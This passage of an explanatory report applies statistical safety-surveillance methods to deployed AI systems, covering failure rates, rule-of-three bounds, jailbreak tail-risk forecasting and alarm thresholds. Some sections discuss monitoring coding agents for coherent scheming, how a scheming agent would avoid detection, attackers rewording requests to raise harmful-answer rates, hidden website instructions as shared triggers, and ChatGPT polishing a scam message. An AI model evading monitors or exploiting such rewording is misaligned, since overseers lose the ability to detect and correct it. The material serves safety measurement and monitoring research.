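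The team therefore built a separate estimate from published user numbers and OpenAI's statement that about 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. They multiplied the resulting number of conversations by OpenAI's published rate of undesired answers for its models. By this estimate, relevant conversations tripled from 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, while those with undesired answers rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. Total harm grew, but the share of conversations that went wrong fell from 60% to 33%. After allowing for uncertainty, the team gave a 59% probability that use was growing while harm per conversation was not.

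This shows why the denominator matters, but the fall in the rate is not independent evidence. The number of conversations appears in both the harm estimate and the exposure estimate, so it largely cancels out. The fall therefore mostly reflects OpenAI's own account of how its models improved, applied to every other company's chatbot as well. OpenAI also measured those shares on deliberately challenging conversations. Failure rates can be many times higher on difficult prompts than in ordinary traffic, so the figures of 2.4 million and 4 million are probably too high.

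### Where the comparison breaks down

A vaccine usually keeps the same composition for years, so evidence about it accumulates. AI systems can change much faster. Anthropic, for example, made three changes that affected the quality of Claude Code within about six weeks in the spring of 2026. For a failure that occurs once every ten days, a CUSUM needs about half a year to detect a doubling. If a new version appears every month, the chart will rarely detect a doubling in one version before the next replaces it. Pooling data from several versions helps only with failures that they share.

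A single user also goes through many versions of an AI system. Suppose that people gradually become dependent on a chatbot over a year in which it changes ten times. The log records which version each person used each day, but nearly everyone switches at about the same time, so a rise in dependency could come from a new version, the season or longer use. Vaccination dates vary between patients, which helps medical studies separate the vaccine's effect from the season's. A staged release, in which some users get the new version before others, creates similar variation, but only while both versions are in service.

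Much of the harm happens outside the AI service's logs. If a parent follows a wrong dose from the service and the child goes to hospital, nobody links the service's record of the dose to the hospital's record of the poisoning. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) treats monitoring real health outcomes as a long-term aim and names separate data stores as an obstacle. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), another proposal modelled on pharmacovigilance, focuses mainly on harms that build up slowly, such as dependency and the loss of skills. It recommends a separate baseline for each user group, because longer sessions may be healthy in adults but a sign of dependency in adolescents. It would also rank findings by severity, so that one grave case could outweigh many mild ones.

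Many AI failures, such as inventing search results, have no natural background rate like the one regulators use for Guillain-Barré syndrome. The usual baseline is an earlier version of the system, so a fault that was there from the start will look normal.

When a harm does have a background rate, some users of a large service will suffer it by coincidence. Suppose that ten in every 100,000 users would die by suicide in a year whatever software they used. With a billion users, that is 100,000 deaths a year, or about 1,900 a week. A death after a conversation therefore does not by itself show that the chatbot contributed. Investigators have one advantage over those who study vaccines, because the transcript may show what the chatbot told the person.

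Medical safety surveillance carries over poorly to deliberate misuse of AI. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trends in AI-assisted cyberattacks and deepfake scams, because attackers don't disclose how often they try and failed attempts go unreported. Recalls of AI tools can also fail. Regulators could end the use of RotaShield, but Abraham and colleagues note that people had copied deepfake tools thousands of times, and no authority can withdraw software that anonymous users around the world already have.

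### Who holds the data

The Vaccine Safety Datalink combines records from several health organisations, none of which made the vaccines being monitored. By contrast, an AI developer usually holds the logs of its own system, defines what counts as a failure, runs the detector and decides what to publish. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) finds that restricted access to company data limits what outside monitors can do.

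*Beyond Training* (2026) proposes that regulators run the reporting system, as they do for drugs, partly because a company may have reasons to hide problems. It considers drug surveillance the right model for monitoring what deployed systems can do, since both concern a product in use rather than at approval. Dai and colleagues see a trade-off in who runs the system. A developer has the fullest information and can fix a fault directly, but may ignore the findings. An outside body can apply public or legal pressure but knows little beyond the reports. A hospital that collects its doctors' complaints about an AI note-taking tool is in between, because it can press the supplier as a customer.

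A regulator that collected only reports would, like VAERS, lack a denominator for calculating rates. AI companies could also submit weekly totals, much as the Datalink's sites do, counting interactions and confirmed failures without sharing any conversations. The totals would be comparable only if the companies used the same definitions and measured their detectors' errors in the same way.

### AI medical devices

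Software that reads scans or predicts illness can count as a medical device, so the medical rules already apply to it. Medical safety surveillance is also a better model for this software than for chatbots. Balendran and colleagues note that regulators mainly approve "locked" systems, which do not change after approval, and a hospital often learns later whether a diagnosis was right.

Only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after release, according to a review cited in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025). The paper describes existing methods as often manual and sporadic, and proposes separate hypothesis tests for changes in the incoming data and for declines in accuracy. The FDA can order a manufacturer to collect data on a device already in use. According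 to Paragon Health Institute's *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (2025), the agency says this authority is limited and it lacks the resources to expand such surveillance much. The institute would therefore concentrate surveillance on devices whose consistency is in doubt.

Balendran and colleagues warn against relying on accuracy statistics alone. For example, a study of software that detects diabetic eye disease in Thai clinics also examined how the software affected patients and nurses' decisions, which error rates don't measure.

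### What the law requires

The EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require reports of certain known events, but none requires a report based only on a statistical rise in failures.

The EU AI Act's *Article 73* requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report any serious incident, and Article 55 sets a similar duty for providers of the most powerful general-purpose models. Article 72 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also require companies to monitor their systems after release, but Mengesha and colleagues found that neither specifies how to analyse the data. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists warning authorities early of potentially harmful patterns as one aim of Article 73. Individual reports without a denominator are a weak basis for detecting such patterns. Reports under Articles 73 and 55 also go to different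 authorities, and Mengesha and colleagues note that nobody has a duty to combine them.

The law firm Cooley explains that a 2026 amendment postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The delay covers the first three sections of Chapter III, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX, so on paper they have applied since August 2026. But the rules on which systems count as high-risk are also in Chapter III, so the two articles probably have little practical effect until those rules apply. The duties for general-purpose models have been in force since August 2025.

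The two state laws are narrower, applying to a handful of frontier developers and covering catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model. California allows 15 days for a report, and from 1 January 2027 New York will allow 72 hours. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that New York also requires a report when a company reasonably believes that an incident has occurred, while California requires one only when an incident has definitely occurred. A statistical alarm could in principle justify such a belief, but few of the failures this kind of monitoring tracks would meet the definition of an incident. IRMI, a risk and insurance publisher, lists what a New York report must contain: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of a model. The list does not include a failure rate or the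 amount of traffic.

Suppose the failure in the running example is an answer that gives a dangerous dose, and that these answers double from 10,000 to 20,000 a day. If the company learns that one of them led to a child's death, the European rules may require it to report that case. None of the three laws explicitly requires it to report the doubling.

Article 88 of the EU Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to report a statistically significant increase in non-serious incidents or expected side effects if it could significantly affect the balance of benefit and risk. The manufacturer must state in its surveillance plan how it will identify such an increase. A similar rule for AI would have to fix the definition of the failure, the unit of counting and the baseline in advance, because a company that could change them afterwards could hide most increases.

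## What can be said about a failure that has never been seen?

An operator may need to know how often an agent would sabotage its user's work, even though no reviewer has found a case. A count of zero can't show that the rate is zero, but it rules out high rates.

Suppose that each of $N$ independent interactions fails with probability $p$. The chance that none of them fails is $(1-p)^N$, or approximately $e^{-pN}$. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

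$$e^{-pN} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

By the *rule of three*, if a failure never appears in *n* random samples, the 95% upper bound on its rate is about 3/*n*. If reviewers read 2,000 random messages a day for a year and find no case of a certain failure, the bound is 3 in 730,000, or 0.41 per 100,000. In a service with a billion messages a day, a rate at that bound would mean about 4,100 failures a day. The true rate may be far below the bound, or zero.

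*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces the rule in medical writing back to 1975 and says that drug regulators require it for side effects that did not occur in any trial. Regulators also use it to assign a frequency to effects that appear only in reports after approval, which can make an effect seem more common than it is. In a trial with 1,500 patients, the upper limit for an effect that nobody had is 1 in 500, which is higher than the estimate of 1 in 1,500 for an effect that one patient had. An operator who lists unseen and observed failures in one table should therefore mark which figures are upper limits.

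### When the detector can miss failures

If a detector flags a share $s$ of true failures, the rate of detected failures is $sp$, and the bound on the true rate $p$ becomes $3/(sN)$. Compared with a perfect detector, the bound is only 11% higher when $s$ is 90%, but a hundred times as high when $s$ is 1%.

This matters for a result OpenAI published in March 2026. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that the company monitored tens of millions of runs by its internal coding agents over five months. No real run reached the highest severity level, which is meant for rare and serious misbehaviour such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, many of them because staff were deliberately provoking the agents. The table shows what zero highest-severity cases would imply for 30 million independent runs.

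| Sensitivity to top-severity cases | Upper bound on the rate | Cases in 30 million runs at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 10 million | 3 |
| 90% | 1 in 9 million | 3.3 |
| 10% | 1 in 1 million | 30 |
| 1% | 1 in 100,000 | 300 |
| Unknown | None | Any number |

The last row applies here. OpenAI says the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, which is some evidence that it is sensitive. If there had been 30 such reports, the rule of three would put the monitor's miss rate below 10% for problems of that kind. But employees report problems they notice, and an agent that was scheming coherently would try not to be noticed. Nobody can measure how many real top-severity cases the monitor would miss, because nobody has a sample of them. Staff can test the monitor on artificial cases, but the result applies to real cases only if both kinds are equally easy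 to spot.

The 30 million runs are also unlikely to be independent. If they came from 30,000 automated jobs that each ran 1,000 times, and every run of a job behaved the same way, the effective sample size would be 30,000 and the bound would be 1 in 10,000 jobs, even with a perfect monitor. If the agents' model changed during the five months, only the runs since the last change count towards a bound for the current model.

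Medical researchers have the same problem with studies that report no serious side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thoroughly the investigators looked for harm, as well as how many patients they followed and for how long. In animal health, *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* notes that absolute proof of absence would require a perfect test of every animal. Veterinary authorities therefore choose a *design prevalence*, a rate of infection they would not want to miss, and calculate the probability that their surveillance would find at least one case if infection were that common. *Sub-national modelling of surveillance sensitivity to inform declaration of disease elimination* applies this approach to past data from the end of wild polio in Nigeria, converting each negative result into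 a probability that a region was free of infection.

An AI operator could make the same calculation. Suppose the operator at first thinks a failure is as likely to never occur as to occur once in a million messages. A detector then checks three million random messages and finds nothing. With a sensitivity of 90%, it would have had a 93% chance of finding at least one case if the failure occurred at that rate, so the operator's probability that the failure never occurs rises from 50% to 94%. With a sensitivity of 10%, it rises only to 57%.

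### Failure types that nobody has named

The rule of three requires a definition of the failure, but some failures are of a type that nobody has thought to look for. Williams and colleagues set a bound on these when they registered their forecasts for GPT-5.4. They made three assumptions:

- The audit of about 700,000 conversations would find every new type of misbehaviour that occurred at least ten times.
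- There were at most ten new types.
- A 5% chance of missing any sufficiently common type was acceptable.

Dividing the 5% among ten types, as in a Bonferroni correction, leaves 0.5% for each. The threshold is then the rate $\theta$ at which a type would have only a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{9} \frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^k}{k!} = 0.005, \qquad \lambda = 700{,}000\,\theta$$

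The solution is $\lambda = 20.0$. A type with 20 expected occurrences appears nine times or fewer in one sample in 200. Dividing 20 by 700,000 gives a rate of 2.86 per 100,000. The audit found no new type, so under these assumptions every new type is rarer than that.

The rule of three gives 0.43 per 100,000 for the same number of conversations. Nearly all of the difference comes from requiring ten occurrences instead of one, as the table of expected occurrences shows.

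| | One possible type | Ten possible types |
|---|---|---|
| One occurrence is enough for discovery | 3.0 | 5.3 |
| Ten occurrences are needed | 15.7 | 20.0 |

Allowing for 100 new types instead of ten would raise the last figure only to about 24, so the guess about the number of types has little effect on it.

The bound is high compared with the rates that matter in a large service. In the running example, a new type at 2.86 per 100,000 would occur 28,600 times a day. Extremist content from GPT-5.2, at 0.8 per 100,000, would have had only about a 6% chance of appearing ten times in a sample of this size. The bound applies to each type separately, so ten new types just below it could together affect almost 29 of every 100,000 answers.

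The assumption that the audit finds every type with ten occurrences is the weakest part of the argument. Williams and colleagues tested it on only one known case, calculator hacking, which their audit would have caught. One success in one attempt is compatible at the 95% level with an audit that finds only 5% of new types. An audit would have to find 29 out of 29 to show that it finds at least 90% of new types.

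More data may not help if the audit misses some types. If an audit misses half of all occurrences at random, a type has to occur twice as often, at about 5.7 per 100,000, to be detected with the same confidence. But an auditing model that doesn't recognise a behaviour as misbehaviour will probably miss every case of it. If the model fails to recognise 10% of types, each new type has a 10% chance of being missed however common it is, while the calculation allows only 0.5%. With ten new types, the chance of missing at least one would be 65%.

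The share of new types of failure that an audit finds depends on the model doing the auditing. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a method in which an AI judge looks for conversations where the user becomes more upset or discouraged, then works out whether ChatGPT did something wrong. On a test set of mixed good and bad behaviour, GPT-5 did better than OpenAI's o3, and o3 better than o1, mostly because the stronger judges found more of the real problems. Sheahan concludes that o1, released about a year earlier, was not capable enough for this kind of audit. Today's judges may well also miss many problems that a later model would find.

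Users' reactions are only a partial guide to violations. Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely as others to violate OpenAI's rules for its models, but if they made up a tenth of all conversations, they would contain only 18% of the violations. In one case, ChatGPT polished a message asking someone for a gift card, probably as part of a romance scam. The judge examined the conversation only because it mistook the emotional pleas in the message for the user's own distress, which Sheahan calls a fortunate catch.

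A better test of an audit would be to invent, say, 100 kinds of misbehaviour, plant ten examples of each in a large sample and count how many kinds the audit finds. People who did not design the audit should invent the kinds, since its designers are likely to think of ones it already looks for.

### How much is still unseen?

*Good-Turing estimation* addresses the total rate of all unseen types together. Alan Turing devised it for codebreaking during the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. It estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a new type from the number of types seen exactly once:

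$$P(\text{next is a new type}) \approx \frac{\text{types seen exactly once}}{\text{observations so far}}$$

Suppose reviewers have confirmed 1,000 randomly drawn failures and sorted them into 60 types, 12 of which contain a single case. The chance that the next failure belongs to an unseen type is then about 12 in 1,000, or 1.2%. If failures of all types together affect 50 of every 100,000 messages, unseen types affect about 0.6 of every 100,000. At a billion messages a day, that is about 6,000 affected messages a day.

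The formula comes from comparing two chances for a type that makes up a share $\pi$ of all failures. The chance that the type is absent from the first $n$ failures and then appears in the next is $\pi(1-\pi)^n$. The chance that it appears exactly once among the first $n$ is $n\pi(1-\pi)^{n-1}$. Dividing the second by $n$ gives almost exactly the first. Adding up each chance over all types, including those nobody has seen, gives the formula.

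The estimate depends on how reviewers sort the cases. If they split "wrong drug dose" by drug, many more types will contain only one case, and the estimated share of unseen types will rise. Retries lower the estimate, because a user who repeats a prompt five times turns one case into five, so reviewers should count each user once per type. When no type has exactly one case, the formula gives zero, which is too low, and the rule of three is safer. The formula also doesn't measure severity, so the unseen 1.2% could be trivial or could include the worst failures.

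### Extrapolating from near misses

A safe answer can still provide information about risk. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that gets a refusal may still get a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance of a harmful answer the prompt's *elicitation probability*. They use the highest values in a small test set to forecast the highest values among many more prompts.

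The method relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in big samples. Let $p$ be the elicitation probability that one prompt in $n$ exceeds. Jones and colleagues assume that the score $-\ln(-\ln p)$ rises linearly with $\ln n$, so $-\ln p$ falls by the same proportion each time $n$ grows tenfold (by a quarter in the invented example below). They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it to larger $n$.

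| Prompt | $-\ln p$ | Chance of a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 1 in 100 (measured) | 9.21 | 0.01% |
| Riskiest 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| Riskiest 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 5.18 | 0.6% |
| Riskiest 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 3.89 | 2% |
| Riskiest 1 in 1,000,000 (forecast) | 2.91 | 5% |

Jones and colleagues tested this method on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight-line method. The remaining errors could be very large, so the average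 error over all settings was a factor of about 50.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which a computer can calculate without generating any answers. In a smaller test that generated whole answers, 75% of the predictions about whether any prompt would produce harmful instructions more than half the time were correct.

The straight line describes only the kinds of prompt in the test set. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that an answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, chosen because the error was large, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

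They attribute such errors to rare kinds of input missing from the test set. In one of their experiments, 0.32% of the prompts were specially optimised attacks. A test set of 44 prompts contained none 87% of the time, while a deployment of 891 prompts contained at least one 94% of the time. If a model's scores on ordinary prompts are a poor guide to its scores on such attacks, a better formula cannot fix the forecast.

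Schwarzer and Niekum therefore fine-tune the model so that its highest scores lie closer to the line. In that experiment, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 on new test sets and also made the worst failures much less likely. They acknowledge that, as with all training against a test, the model can learn to score well without becoming safer. The training also needs a large set of examples that includes the rare kinds of prompt, so it offers little protection against kinds that nobody has collected.

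### Sampling from a deliberately unsafe model

*Importance sampling* makes a rare failure common and then corrects for having done so. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, create an unsafe version of a model by shifting its internal activity in a direction associated with harmful answers. They generate answers $x_1,\dots,x_k$ to one prompt with the unsafe version and calculate how probable each of them would have been under the original model:

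$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} h(x_i)\,\frac{P_{\text{original}}(x_i)}{P_{\text{unsafe}}(x_i)}$$

Here $h$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one. Suppose 100 of 500 answers from the unsafe version are harmful, and the unsafe version is 2,000 times as likely as the original to produce each of those 100. The estimate for the original is then 0.2 divided by 2,000, or 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 500 answers sampled from the original would include no harmful ones 95% of the time.

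Angell and colleagues compared their estimates with direct counts from 10,000 answers per prompt and got similar results with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. When Llama 3.1 8B gave its single most likely answer to each of 313 harmful requests, 1.6% of the answers were harmful. When it gave 10,000 random answers to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer, so a safety test with one answer per prompt misses nearly all of this risk.

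The method works well only if the unsafe version fails in the same ways as the original. If the original has a kind of failure that the unsafe version almost never produces, most estimates will be too low and a few will be enormous. Counting failures in 10,000 answers also can't confirm the smallest estimates, one of which was 5 in a trillion. The method requires the model's weights. It also requires a judge that recognises harm, so it doesn't solve the problem of missed failures. Schwarzer and Niekum add that provoking many severe failures can itself be dangerous, even in a test.

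An outsider who can only send prompts to a model can use *subset simulation*, which reaches a rare event through a series of less rare ones. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used it to find prompts that make a model write extremely long answers, which waste computing power. One of their tests was on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at medium reasoning effort:

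1. They generated 1,000 random prompts and kept the 10% with the longest answers, which had at least 492 tokens.
2. They varied these prompts slightly and kept only variants whose answers also had at least 492 tokens. The longest 10% of answers in the new set had at least 1,022.
3. They repeated this once more, which raised the limit to 2,243 tokens.
4. In the final set, 23% of the answers reached the target of 6,000 tokens.

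The estimated probability is $0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.23$, or about 1 in 4,300. The whole search took 3,700 prompts, and direct sampling with that many prompts would have found about one such answer. For GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning effort, the chance of an answer of at least 20,000 tokens was 1.3%.

These figures don't measure how often the failure happens in real use, because the random prompts are strings of 40 tokens that no normal user would write. Anthropic's safety filter blocked 73% of those in the first set. Generating the prompts differently changed some estimates for other models by a factor of up to 100. Eshra and colleagues therefore offer the figures only as a standard for comparing models. Subset simulation also needs a measure that rises gradually towards the failure. Length does this, but an agent may delete a user's files without first showing a milder form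 of the same behaviour.

### The limits of testing for extreme reliability

Engineers faced the same difficulty when software began to control aircraft. A common target for flight-critical systems was at most one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in 1993 that measuring such reliability by testing is infeasible. Even 10,000 copies running side by side would need about 34 years.

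Butler and Finelli also rejected the popular assumption that versions of a program written by different teams fail independently. Experiments had shown that different programmers make related mistakes. If failures were independent, two versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours would fail together only once in ten billion hours, but testing for independence at such low rates would take as long as testing the whole system. The same objection applies to multiplying an AI model's rate of misbehaviour by its monitor's miss rate. If the model misbehaves once in 100,000 runs and the monitor misses one case in 10,000, the product is one in a billion. That is the rate of missed misbehaviour only if the monitor is no more likely to miss the cases that matter most.

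Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year by asking what a clean record says about the future. For someone who starts without strong beliefs about the failure rate, the chance that a system with $t$ hours of failure-free operation will last another $m$ hours is about

$$\frac{t}{t+m}$$

After a clean year, the chance of a second clean year is only about 50%. Good development practice and experience with similar products can justify more confidence, but in their view not nearly enough to support a claim of one failure in a billion hours. They concluded that nobody could know in advance that such systems were safe enough, not that the systems were unsafe.

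An AI service collects data much faster than an aircraft does. In the running example, a perfect detector could confirm a failure rate below one in a billion messages after three days without a failure. But the same traffic also gives the failure a billion chances to occur each day. If even one case would be unacceptable, an unchanged model must run for 19 months without a failure before there is a 95% chance that the next month will be clean, and few models stay in service unchanged for that long.

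### New abilities, adversaries and shared triggers

All these bounds assume that future interactions resemble past ones. If a developer lets an assistant make payments for the first time, a log of ten billion earlier conversations contains no trials of that ability. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that even a sample weighted towards risky conversations could miss a failure caused by a new ability, because the old conversations may never involve that ability.

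An attacker can try thousands of wordings of a harmful request, keep the one that works best and share it. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each harmful request 25 times without trying to get around the safeguards. For one request to spread prejudice, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Llama 3.1 8B rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28% with the most effective wording. Even if ten million ordinary users never received a harmful answer, the operator would still know little about how often such an attacker would succeed. Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts only on prompts that did not adapt to the model's answers and left adaptive attackers to later work.

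A shared trigger can make many interactions fail at once. For example, an agent might misread a certain date, or a hidden instruction might appear on a website that millions of agents consult. Until the trigger appears, every message is safe, so more messages do not strengthen the evidence. The number of independent trials is the number of times the trigger could have appeared. If it could appear on any day, a clean year counts as 365 trials, even with a billion messages a day. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of 0.8% a day, or about once in four months. If the trigger is a future date, the number of trials is zero, and the operator can learn about the failure only by creating the condition in a test, for example by setting the system's clock forward.

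## Where should the threshold be set, and how many alarms can people handle?

An operator who knows the average run length or the false discovery rate knows how often alarms will be false. Whether that is too often depends on the consequences of a false alarm and of missing a real failure.

Let $P$ be the probability, given all the evidence so far, that a failure or a rise in its rate is real. Let $C_F$ be the extra cost of acting when nothing is wrong and $C_M$ the extra cost of doing nothing when the failure is real. Acting then has an expected cost of $(1-P)\,C_F$, and doing nothing has an expected cost of $P\,C_M$. Acting is cheaper when

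$$(1-P)\,C_F < P\,C_M \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad P > \frac{C_F}{C_F + C_M}$$

Only the ratio of the two costs matters. The ratios in the table are invented.

| Possible problem and response | Cost of a miss, if a false alarm costs 1 | Act if the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Overused word; withdraw the new version | 0.05 | 95% |
| Invented search results; withdraw the new version | 1 | 50% |
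| Dangerous doses; switch off medical answers | 9 | 10% |
| Usable help with a nerve agent; suspend the model | 999 | 0.1% |

The threshold also depends on how the operator will respond to an alarm. Reading one conversation takes a couple of minutes, while switching off medical answers affects millions of people, so the operator should start reading at a much lower probability of failure than would justify switching anything off.

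*Counting the Bandages* (2026) applies this reasoning to an AI model that checks financial figures drafted by another AI. The model's instructions put the time lost at 27 minutes for a full check and 10 hours for a missed error. The check takes 27 minutes whether or not it finds an error, so missing an error loses 600 − 27 = 573 minutes more than catching it. The threshold is therefore 27/(27 + 573), or 4.5%, and a full check saves time on average whenever errors are more common than that.

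In the running example, 0.9% of flags are true, so reviewers read about 112 flags, on average, to find one real failure. At two minutes per flag, that takes about 3 hours and 45 minutes. Reading a random flag is therefore worthwhile only if missing a failure is at least as bad as losing that much of a reviewer's time, which is easily true of a dangerous dose for a child but not of a clumsy joke.

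When an alarm is about a rate, the operator also needs to judge how likely a change was before seeing the counts. Suppose the counts are 22 times as probable under a doubled failure rate as under the normal one. If the operator initially thought a new version had a 1% chance of doubling the rate, the probability that it did is now about 18%, and withdrawing the version makes sense if a miss does more than 4.5 times as much harm as a false alarm. If the version was risky and the initial chance was 20%, the probability is now 85%. An operator who relies on a fixed significance level of 5% ignores both the initial chance and the harm from each kind of error.

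### Costs are judgements

A company can use data to estimate how many people would lose access to medical answers for a day and roughly how many dangerous doses the shutdown would prevent, but it can't calculate how many lost answers are as bad as one poisoned child. The company also bears most of the losses from false alarms, through lost revenue and engineers' time, while its users and the people around them suffer most of the harm from missed failures. A company that counts only its own losses will therefore set its thresholds too high.

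The operator should therefore agree on how bad a false alarm is relative to a miss before an alarm occurs, and record the ratio and who agreed to it. The formula can also be used to calculate the ratio that a threshold implies. A manager who insists on 95% certainty before withdrawing a version is treating a false alarm as 19 times as bad as a miss, which few people would defend if the failure were a dangerous dose.

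A well-chosen threshold can't make up for a poor detector. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested detectors of AI-written text. One of them, Pangram, flagged about 15% of abstracts presumed to be human-written, although some of these may have been written with AI. Raising its threshold from 0.4 to 0.5 barely changed that figure but increased the share of AI rewrites it missed from 10.5% to 13.5%.

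### A fixed number of reviews

The cost rule assumes that the operator can act on every case above the threshold. In the running example, reviewers can read only 2,000 of about a million daily flags. If they choose at random, those 2,000 will include about 18 true failures.

Suppose the operator raises the detector's threshold until its specificity is 99.9999% and its sensitivity is only 30%. The detector then flags 3,000 real failures and 1,000 harmless messages a day. Three in four flagged messages are real failures, so reviewers who check 2,000 of them find about 1,500 failures, more than 80 times as many as before.

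| | Original threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Flags a day | 1,008,990 | 4,000 |
| True failures among them | 9,000 | 3,000 |
| True failures found in 2,000 reviews | 18 | 1,500 |
| Failures never flagged | 1,000 | 7,000 |

The stricter detector misses 70% of all failures, and the missed failures are unlikely to be a random sample. A detector tends to give its highest scores to failures that resemble the examples its developers had in mind, such as an English answer that plainly states a wrong dose of a common painkiller. A wrong dose in a minor language, or one spread over several messages, may never reach the threshold. Reviewers could therefore confirm 1,500 failures a day but see only a few kinds.

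When the same reviewers handle several kinds of failure, they should rank flags by harm as well as probability. If all reviews take equally long, they should start with the flags where the probability of a failure multiplied by the harm from missing it is highest. A flag with a 2% chance of being a failure 100 times as harmful as a wrong dose should come before a flag with a 75% chance of being a wrong dose.

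When people can check only a few alarms, only the top of the ranking matters. *PremiseCheck* (2026) describes a system that looks for factual errors in reviews of scientific papers, where 4.8% of comments contain one. In a simulation, the 5% of comments it ranked most suspicious contained errors two to three times as often as random comments did. Simply asking GPT-5.5 to judge the comments gave a similar area under the ROC curve, but the comments it ranked highest contained errors only slightly more often than random ones.

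### Sampling what the detector did not flag

An operator who reviews only flagged messages cannot learn what the detector misses, so some reviews should go to messages below the threshold. Dividing the 2,000 daily reviews as in the table reduces confirmed failures from 1,500 to about 1,276 a day.

| Messages | Reviews a day | Failures found |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged at the stricter threshold | 1,700 | 1,275 a day |
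| Flagged only at the original threshold | 200 | 1.2 a day |
| Not flagged at either threshold | 100 | 1 in 27 years |

The second row is the most informative about missed failures. After a month, reviewers will have confirmed about 36 cases in it, enough to estimate the 6,000 daily failures in that group to within about 17% and to see which kinds the stricter threshold misses. The last row is nearly useless for the failure in the example, but it can reveal common problems that nobody has defined. A problem that affects one message in 1,000 would turn up about every ten days, if the reviewers recognised it.

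Checking a small sample of unflagged cases provides little reassurance. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), people checked 31 answers that an AI judge had passed and found no missed errors. By the rule of three, up to about 10% of such answers could still contain a missed error. The study also gives a reason to check flags before dismissing them as false. Of 25 flags that seemed false according to the test's labels, 22 pointed to real errors of another kind, two came from faulty labels and one was unclear.

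*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates errors in SNAP, the US food-assistance programme, to estimate the value of reviewing cases the AI did not flag. When the AI detected fewer errors than expected, 17 jurisdictions still reached their target if staff reviewed only flagged cases, and 25 did if staff also reviewed unflagged cases in the ordinary way.

### How people respond to false alarms

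People who hear mostly false alarms may start to ignore all of them, which hospitals call *alarm fatigue*. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded all 2,558,760 alarms, including silent text messages, from the patient monitors in 77 intensive-care beds at a San Francisco hospital over 31 days. Audible alarms averaged 187 per bed per day, so a nurse with two patients would hear one about every four minutes. Specially trained nurse scientists checked 12,671 alarms about irregular heart rhythms and judged 88.8% of them false. Precision ranged from 3.3% for one kind of slow heartbeat to 68.7% for ventricular fibrillation, according to *An algorithm strategy for precise patient monitoring in a connected healthcare enterprise*.

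Even correct alarms were often useless. Of 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to need treatment. Other alarms repeatedly signaled a condition the staff already knew about. Drew and colleagues recommend sounding the alarm for one such condition, atrial fibrillation, only when it starts and ends. An AI operator can similarly raise one alarm per incident instead of one for every day the rate stays high.

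The study counted alarms but did not measure how nurses responded to them. The evidence that alarm fatigue causes harm comes mainly from investigations of single cases. In one case that became public in 2010, a patient's monitor gave several low-heart-rate alarms before the patient's heart stopped, and nobody working on the unit remembered hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* cites research in which nurses ignored alarms or switched them off.

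Industrial control rooms have explicit limits. The best-known come from publication 191 of the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA), now in its fourth edition as EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024). IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), a chemical engineers' guide, combines figures from the previous edition with those of an American standard and an international one:

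- In steady operation, an operator should get about one alarm every ten minutes. More than two is poor.
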